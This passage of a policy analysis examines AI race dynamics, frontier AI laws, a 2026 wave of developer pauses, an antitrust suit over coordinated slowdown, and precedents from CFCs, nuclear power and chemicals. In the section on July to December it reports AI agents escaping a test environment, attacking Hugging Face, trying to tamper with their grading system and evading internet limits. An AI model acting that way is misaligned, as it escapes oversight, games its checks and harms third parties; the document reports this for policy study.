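Stated reasons are weaker evidence than conduct. A developer that wanted to abandon an expensive promise for commercial reasons would have a strong incentive to blame its competitors, and it would write the same document as a developer that really feared them. Anthropic's clause could, in principle, help distinguish the two motives. If the company had a highly capable model and a clear lead, and went ahead without a strong safety argument, fear of rivals would be a poor explanation. Until somebody builds such a model, the clause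 shows how Anthropic wants others to expect it to behave.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

If expectations influence developers, how people talk about the competition might matter too. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguishes the dangers of an actual race, and of somebody winning it, from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. That description can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes caution look like losing and rivals look like enemies.

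Askell and colleagues' condition for cooperation can illustrate the argument. In the example given earlier, a developer does best to cooperate if it is more than 67 per cent sure that its rival will do so. Suppose that it is 75 per cent sure, and then hears the rival's executives and politicians declare that they must win at any cost. If its confidence falls to 60 per cent, it does best to cut corners, even though the payoffs and each developer's supply of chips are unchanged. The rival sees this and loses confidence in turn, so the declaration becomes true even if it was false when made. Wendt's general argument about states allows for the same spiral.

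Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), when a supposed race between the United States and China to build superintelligence had become a common argument for developing AI faster. He argued that the evidence for such a race was much weaker than the idea's prominence suggested, and that policies based on it could start one. Chinese companies were certainly competing to build good models, but that is different from a national effort to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. An effort of that kind would make a rival most afraid to slow down.

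One objection is that the incentives to race exist whatever people call them. The developers in Gan's model never communicate, yet the prize for commercial leadership still makes them race. Persuading every executive to stop using the word "race" would not shrink that prize. Talk of a race may also be accurate, in which case suppressing it would leave the public less well informed.

Which side is right depends on how strong the incentives are. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning matters most in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a change in expectations alone can switch developers from pacing to racing. Outside that region, rhetoric makes little difference.

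Talking raised sellers' profits in Fonseca and Normann's experiments, which is some evidence that communication can change behavior even when incentives stay the same. But those sellers talked directly to one another and had clear opportunities to coordinate. A speech about beating China reaches investors, voters and regulators as well as rivals, and a rival may discount it as lobbying.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company cites its earlier pause, which it decided on without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It argues that common standards would spare cautious companies a competitive disadvantage. If so, information about rivals' standards could change OpenAI's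 conduct without any change in compute. OpenAI also defends competition in the post, saying it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, so the company is asking for common limits on rivalry rather than for fewer rivals.

### Duties to disclose and duties to act

Unlike a speech, a law can change what a developer expects of its rivals, because the developer knows they face the same penalty. Anthropic thinks third-party oversight of all relevant frontier developers is probably the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice. The laws passed so far differ in how much they require developers to do beyond publishing information.

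The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. A developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose restraint directly by ordering a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

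California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mostly on disclosure. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework, report on the risks of new models and notify the state of serious incidents. They may not retaliate against employees who report certain dangers. The law sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop, but it penalises a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives the state some power to enforce promises that used to be voluntary.

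That power has two weaknesses. A developer can amend its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law holds the company only to the latest version. The maximum penalty is also small for a large developer. It is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic pays SpaceX for compute about every 35 minutes at the price agreed in May 2026. Reputation and the threat of stricter laws probably deter a large developer more than the fine.

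New York's RAISE Act began as a restriction on deployment and became mainly a disclosure law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and focused it on published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect in January 2027, so there is no record of compliance to examine.

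Evidence on the other two laws consists mostly of documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers risk assessment, security, incident response and outside expertise. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. The new document is good evidence that law changed what OpenAI publishes, but not that it made any model safer or delayed a release.

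Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. One practical reason is that laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways. But if California can penalise a company only for breaking the framework it published under the law, a stronger promise in another document may remain voluntary.

Disclosure could still change conduct indirectly. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on strong evidence about their safeguards, and OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes its own safeguards. Published frameworks and incident reports supply some of that evidence. Proof that every rival is careful would strengthen Anthropic's obligation to delay, while OpenAI could be released from some of its requirements if even one rival were shown to be careless. A law that required only disclosure would then reinforce whatever the developers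 were already doing.

### How concentration affects the reach of law

Compute and revenue determine whom the laws cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, an exemption Anthropic also recommends. They also mean that the same law would cover less of the industry if it were more fragmented.

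Suppose one company uses 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. If four companies split that compute equally, each would use 7.5 × 10²⁵, which would fall below California's compute threshold but stay above the European one. An analyst might find more safety testing in the concentrated industry than in the fragmented one and attribute the difference to concentration, when part of it came from where California set its threshold.

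The compute thresholds exclude fewer companies than they seem to. Assuming, reasonably, that an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second in training, about 3,000 of them can reach the European threshold in a little over three months. Many companies can rent that many. SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five American developers at the end of 2025, could have reached California's threshold in under five days by using all its chips. As chips become cheaper, the compute thresholds will cover more companies, and California will rely more on its revenue test to limit its law to a few.

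Better training methods have the opposite effect. Anthropic illustrates ordinary progress with a threefold annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, so a developer could build an equally dangerous model without reaching California's threshold. Legislators have to keep adjusting a compute threshold if they want it to keep matching the level of danger.

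Concentration also makes a law easier to enforce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and colleagues, argues that a government can use compute to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the resources and enforce rules. All of this is easier when a few companies design the chips, make them and run the largest data centres. A regulator could ask a handful of cloud providers to report very large training runs and check their reports against chip sales. If thousands of small suppliers sold the chips, a developer could more easily assemble a large system unnoticed. This monitoring depends on the concentration of suppliers, so it would remain possible even if many more developers shared the chips.

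Sastry and colleagues also warn that such powers carry risks, including intrusions on privacy and further concentration of power. The few companies under supervision may know more than their regulator and have the money to influence the rules. A government that relies on one chip maker to monitor everyone else may hesitate to antagonise it.

A government may not enforce rules even when enforcement is easier. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, although the chip supply was as concentrated as before.

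## The attempt to slow frontier development in 2026

In the second half of 2026, several frontier developers paused parts of their work and asked for common limits on the speed of development, while the US government declined to impose any. These events came within a year of the latest full estimates of who uses how much compute, so they allow a rough test of whether concentration, or something else, predicted the developers' behavior.

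### From July to December

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

On 28 July, employees of several leading developers published an open letter that referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Fudenberg and Koh, who appear to describe the same letter, report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace development.

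OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in August. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

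Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and three days later he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Later in September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The table lists what the developers gave up with each act.

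| Date | Act | What the developer gave up | For how long | Condition about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for deployment, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the learning; until 28 August for the large run | None |
| August | Anthropic pauses some training and testing | Its riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | None |
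| 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise access for evaluators | Some secrecy | No end date | None, though OpenAI was answering Anthropic |
| 12 September | Musk and Hassabis express support | Nothing | – | – |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses again | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | None |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | No new date | None |
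| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Some freedom over internal safety controls | No end date | None, though they signed together |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next flagship model | The start of its main training | At least six weeks | None |

Three of the five developers had mentioned their rivals' conduct in their safety frameworks, but none of these pauses formally depended on what rivals did. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The letter of 28 July therefore seems to have overstated how much competition prevents a developer from slowing down alone, at least for a few weeks.

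OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about whether it would slow down to avoid a danger that all developers share. A company whose own agents have just attacked somebody has private reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and OpenAI could expect to bear much of the cost of another escape itself. In the models discussed earlier, by contrast, developers race because most of the danger falls on others or would strike no matter who won.

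### Endorsement, pause, audit and limit

Endorsements came quickly because they committed the speakers to little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would not have prevented the July attack, because about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released.

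The pauses were real but short. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November decision moved pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

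Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a delay. If three developers are level and one arrives six weeks late, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33 to about 31 per cent. A developer might accept that loss but refuse to wait a year. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and six weeks is about 12 per cent of the shorter period.

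Outside auditing made more lasting progress. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish.

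These terms followed a dispute in which, Reuters reported, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. The companies also choose their evaluators, which could make the evaluators reluctant to offend them.

Gan predicted that audits would not slow the race, and Reuters notes that developers present evaluators as a way to build AI safely without slowing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators can help sustain pacing, but only by letting rivals see a developer's hidden progress. The October arrangement may not make that progress visible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about compute and training as too commercially sensitive to publish. If METR reports on risks but not on speed, Anthropic's rivals will learn that it is careful but not whether it is racing.

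The White House accord extended the idea of auditing to all five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates, along with the chip maker Nvidia. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and accept four layers of control:

- internal controls during training and deployment
- internal teams that check whether those controls work
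- outside auditors
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". It did not include a slowdown, which is probably why Meta signed it two weeks after Mark Zuckerberg had questioned the need for one.

Nobody secured a binding limit on the speed of frontier development. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

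### What a limit on speed would look like

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out principles for a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would restrict both the use of AI to improve itself and the general pace of frontier development. UA.News reports that, to restrict the general pace, Amodei considered limiting the compute developers devote to capabilities but preferred to bar them from training or deploying models above certain thresholds without adequate safeguards.

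His limit on self-improvement is more specific. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more powerful new model to improve its successors. Even if each model could build the next one instantly, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however many chips the developer had. The rule would restrain developers most when AI research was moving fastest, and would hardly matter if a generation took two years to build. Developers could still use older models, and the proposal has narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work.

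Anthropic adopted a weaker version for itself. It will wait 14 days after training a model before using it for capability research, which by the same reasoning would allow 26 generations a year. The company could also abandon this rule at any time.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Under it, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and society would limit how far AI could exceed people. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the idea to a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress. Unlike Amodei, OpenAI did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

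OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability P to a text divided into N pieces, its perplexity is

P^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which can change the score. If two models give the same text a probability of e^(−200), but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 120, their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.3, although they predict the text equally well. Developers would have to agree on the text and the method before they could use perplexity to determine who was ahead. OpenAI nevertheless promised to publish its own perplexity over time, which would reveal more about how fast it was progressing than a safety audit would.

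### Why September 2026?

The leaders of four of the five American developers with the most compute backed pacing within a day, as the small-numbers hypothesis predicts. Each could easily find out what the others thought. If there had been fifty developers of similar size, Amodei would have learned little about the other forty-six from three replies. The episode also fits Fonseca and Normann's finding that talking helps most in medium-sized markets.

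A few developers had dominated compute for years without trying to slow frontier development. Concentration among the five developers, as measured by the HHI, hardly changed during 2025, so it cannot explain why they acted in September 2026 instead of a year earlier. The compute figures for 2026 are incomplete, but they show large movements of chips between developers and no obvious jump in concentration before September.

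Amodei's account of his earlier views supports the same point. He thought the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available at the time. By 2026, he thought delay had become more valuable because researchers could put the extra time to good use.

Concentration could still have been what Waltz calls a permissive cause. The small number of developers may have made a common position possible, while something else made them want one. Testing this would require knowing how a less concentrated AI industry would have responded to a similar shock, and no such industry existed.

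Concentration of capability might be a better predictor than concentration of compute. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic had come to dominate the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up. A lead in capability can grow much faster than a share of chips. If the two companies had extended their lead during the summer, they might have felt safer about slowing down, and the compute estimates would not have shown the change. This explains their pauses better than it explains Musk's support, because SpaceXAI used the least compute of the five, and a company that is behind gains from a slowdown only if it can use the time to catch up.

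The size of a developer's share of compute did not predict its response either. The developer with the fifth-most compute at the end of 2025 endorsed pacing, while the one with the fourth-most did not. OpenAI and Anthropic, which ranked first and third, announced the clearest pauses. DeepMind, which ranked second, is not known to have made a comparable one.

### The attack, the staff and the motives of the companies

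The July attack explains the timing better than compute does. It came shortly before the first pauses, and Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons. Less severe incidents had also occurred at Anthropic, so both developers that paused in August had seen their own systems misbehave. By making the hazard seem higher, the attack may also have moved developers into Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where a public call for pacing could change their conduct. However, Amodei said no safety incident had caused Anthropic's November delay, so the attack cannot be the whole explanation.

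Employees pressed for restraint throughout. The letter appeared 15 days after the attack ended and more than six weeks before Amodei's essay. The researcher Jacob Coxon had also resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which according to Alberto had made safety concerns mainstream by the time the essay appeared. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed some of this reporting when he announced the delay.

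Employees have influence because frontier developers compete for the same small group of researchers. In his second essay, Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, norms among researchers can spread from one developer to another without an agreement between managers. This mechanism depends on researchers having several employers to choose from, so merging the developers into one project would weaken it.

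The employees' influence is hard to separate from the attack's, because the attack alarmed the employees too. It would help to have a case where a company had a serious incident but its staff stayed quiet, or where staff revolted without an incident.

Fear of regulation is a less convincing explanation. Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid stricter laws, but the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected sweeping AI legislation, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Amodei was asking for stricter rules than Washington was likely to impose. His November proposal would also let states go further than federal law and would leave developers liable for harm. Anthropic's lobbying may not always have been so demanding. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised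 revisions, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.

Critics suspected commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition can produce a race to the bottom but objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to all developers could preserve Anthropic's lead. A company that talks about the danger of its product also advertises the product's power. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion.

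Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced a delay and proposed stricter rules. He would have had less reason to do so if the essay had been mainly a way to impress investors before the sale, though he may still have wanted to keep Anthropic's lead. Anthropic may also have been short of chips. A developer that postpones training can use the same compute to serve paying customers, so it might lose very little by waiting. Records of how Anthropic used the chips between November and January would show how much revenue and research it gave up.

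Geopolitics shaped the content of the proposals more clearly than their timing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to protect American dominance. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". If a growing American lead over China made the developers willing to slow down, they should become less willing when Chinese models catch up.

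Internal documents could help distinguish between several of these explanations by showing when executives decided to pause and what they expected their rivals to do. The FTC may obtain some of these documents. The law firm Baker Botts expects the agency's investigation of several AI companies to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The developers' later conduct will also provide evidence. If Anthropic extends its delay after a rival releases a much stronger model, its fear of falling behind was weaker than its executives have often claimed.

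### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this reduces the value of a subscription (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their main evidence of an agreement is the public statements of 12 September. They also cite the July letter to claim that the companies began to coordinate months earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026).

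The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding among themselves whether to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also notes that they do not mind companies asking the government for regulation.

The suit was brought under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, including price fixing and bare restrictions on output, "per se", without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight consider the choice between these approaches decisive. If a court decides that a pacing agreement is a bare restriction on output, a safety argument probably won't save it. Safety arguments have a poor record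 regardless. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because competition among engineers would endanger the public.

The wording of an agreement therefore matters a great deal. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second would be much easier to defend, but it would leave the developers free to race.

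Output is also harder to define for AI than for steel. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025. If it moved a fifth of its research compute to customers, they would have about 20 per cent more computing capacity now but probably a worse model later. The plaintiffs would have to show that the worse model would hurt customers more than the extra capacity would help them.

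They must also prove that an agreement existed. Companies may lawfully make similar decisions independently, even when each can see what the others are doing. Musk said Amodei was right but did not specify a speed, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have decided separately to pause. The same features that make the September endorsements a weak way to slow AI therefore help the defence.

None of the four companies had commented publicly on the suit by 19 September, and the suit's status since then is unclear. Amodei had addressed the legal question before the suit, saying it would help if the government mediated discussions between developers or issued a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman had welcomed common federal standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

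### For and against an exemption

Four companies can agree more easily than forty, but an agreement among companies that control most of a market can do customers more harm and leaves them fewer alternatives. The four defendants used about 84 per cent of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025, but only about 32 per cent of the compute operating worldwide. Neither figure would settle the case, because a court would define the market by what subscribers could switch to. The plaintiffs would want a narrow market and the defendants a broad one.

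If the market experiments are a guide, two developers might restrain each other without communicating, and the Sherman Act would not apply to them. Five developers would probably have to communicate, which would expose them to suits like this one. The law may therefore obstruct pacing most when an industry is about as concentrated as frontier AI is now.

Supporters of an exemption can point to Gan's scenario, in which one developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection when they do research together, but Holland & Knight say it only partly covers pacing. An exemption would let developers compare their progress and agree on when to stop without risking a lawsuit each time they met.

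Gold (2026) reports that senators sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. This seems to go further than the narrow waiver Amodei had requested in public. The administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from competitors.

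David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, similarly criticised Amodei's proposed rules, arguing that safety requirements impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb and small ones cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Rules meant to slow frontier development could therefore make the industry more concentrated. A revenue threshold like California's would reduce this problem, but advocates of AI safety point out that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

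Others deny that developers need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put up for debate in November the related argument that existing principles can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. That argument is more plausible for shared safety tests than for an agreement on the pace of development. Even with good intentions, executives who meet regularly to discuss training schedules could easily end up discussing prices or customers.

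Congress could require developers that use an exemption to release downloadable versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes. Smaller companies could then build on these models, which would offset some of the harm to competition. But developers cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and a fixed schedule would put pressure on evaluators to approve models. The proposal would allow cooperation at the frontier in exchange for making capable models more widely available, so its effect on safety depends heavily on how good the evaluations are.

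An exemption would also permit developers to slow down without requiring them to. A careless company could refuse to join, and Zuckerberg's response in September suggests at least one large developer might. A statute that set the same limit for every developer would avoid both problems, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Amodei emphasized legislation more in November than in September, writing that only a legal mandate could ensure universal compliance. Such a statute would need a majority in Congress and either the signature of a president who has rejected the idea or enough votes to override his veto.

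## Evidence from other industries

Other industries range from a handful of firms to thousands, a much wider range than frontier AI has had. In several of them, one careless firm could endanger all the others. The most useful cases are industries where many firms cooperated or a small group failed to, because the number of firms and the strength of enforcement predict opposite outcomes there.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

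Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In the 1980s five companies made them in the United States. DuPont produced about half of the American total and about a quarter of the world's. The American HHI was therefore at least about 3,100, well above the figure for the five AI developers.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the producers fought further limits, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. In 1986 DuPont supported an international limit. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s. As late as March 1988, DuPont's chairman told senators that the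 evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments soon agreed to phase out CFCs instead of halving their use.

DuPont was the dominant producer of CFCs throughout, so concentration is a poor explanation for its change of position on regulation. The evidence had changed and public alarm had grown, especially after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Substitutes also mattered because they cost more than CFCs, and a company that switched alone would have lost customers to competitors still selling CFCs. Once the law made every company switch, the one best placed to make substitutes stood to gain. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont supported regulation largely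 for this reason.

Concentration among producers probably made it easier to phase out CFCs. Governments needed the cooperation of only a few companies and had few factories to watch, and a producer as large as DuPont could pay for research into substitutes. But the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which no group of American companies could have done.

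Later cheating suggests that small producers and users are harder to police. Air measurements showed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising again after 2012. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found small foam makers using the gas. The measurements exposed the cheating without relying on anyone's reports, but regulators have no similar way to detect a model that a developer keeps to itself.

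AI developers also have no safer substitute that a law could require their customers to buy. But a developer with better safety methods than its rivals could still profit from a strict standard, and critics suspect Anthropic of hoping to do so. DuPont's example suggests that a standard can be useful even when a company supports it out of self-interest.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

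In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded by building an unusually strong system of mutual oversight, although there were far too many of them to rely on unspoken restraint. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied the system as a model for oil companies, counted 26 utilities running 104 reactors at 66 sites around 2010, after mergers had reduced the number of utilities. With 26 utilities of equal size, the HHI would have been 385. In the price-war model, 26 sellers can cooperate only if they give next period's profit a weight of at least 0.96, compared with 0.80 for five.

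*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes a surprising success for self-regulation in the US nuclear power industry. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees portrays safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling and gives much of the credit for the improvement since then to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in December 1979. The title refers to the utilities' shared risk. Another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them, so each utility's business depended on how the worst operator behaved.

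INPO inspects every site every two years. A team of about 20 people prepares for two weeks, spends two more at the plant and then writes its report. A third of the team works for INPO permanently, another third is on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. Once a year, INPO's president meets the utilities' chief executives in private and shows them every site's grade, which the public never sees. Grades run from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose site has a 4 must explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

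Government enforcement backs this system. INPO tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, about serious problems at particular sites. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The paper also repeats Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

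INPO's own effect on safety is hard to measure because it inspects every plant, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because the NRC and the nuclear insurers also inspected plants. Not everyone accepts that the NRC became an effective regulator. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused it of favouring the industry and pointed to "high priority" safety issues that had stayed open for nearly 20 years. Good official ratings don't prove that a plant is safe. The NRC had placed the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in its best category shortly before serious damage to the lid of its reactor vessel was discovered in 2002.

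The nuclear case nevertheless shows that firms can maintain strict mutual inspection even when there are many of them. It is weaker evidence on whether they could do so while racing each other. In INPO's early years, utilities mostly served separate territories at regulated prices, so a utility that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a faster rival.

Electric utilities behaved very differently under weaker oversight. When political opposition blocked government rules on coal ash, the toxic residue of coal-fired power stations, utilities relied on a voluntary plan from their trade group. In 2008 a dam in eastern Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected.

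### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed chemical companies in general, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 by requiring its members, about 180 firms that made most of the industry's output, to adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

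The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. A company had to work continually to reduce its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. It assessed its own progress each year, with no outside check. The association could expel members that persistently broke the rules, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was that antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

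To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, counting a pound of the most toxic as much as 5,000 pounds of the least. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and tracked whether its actual emissions were moving above or below the prediction.

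Members improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or plants. That stricter test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so an analyst who looked only at members might have concluded that the programme was highly successful.

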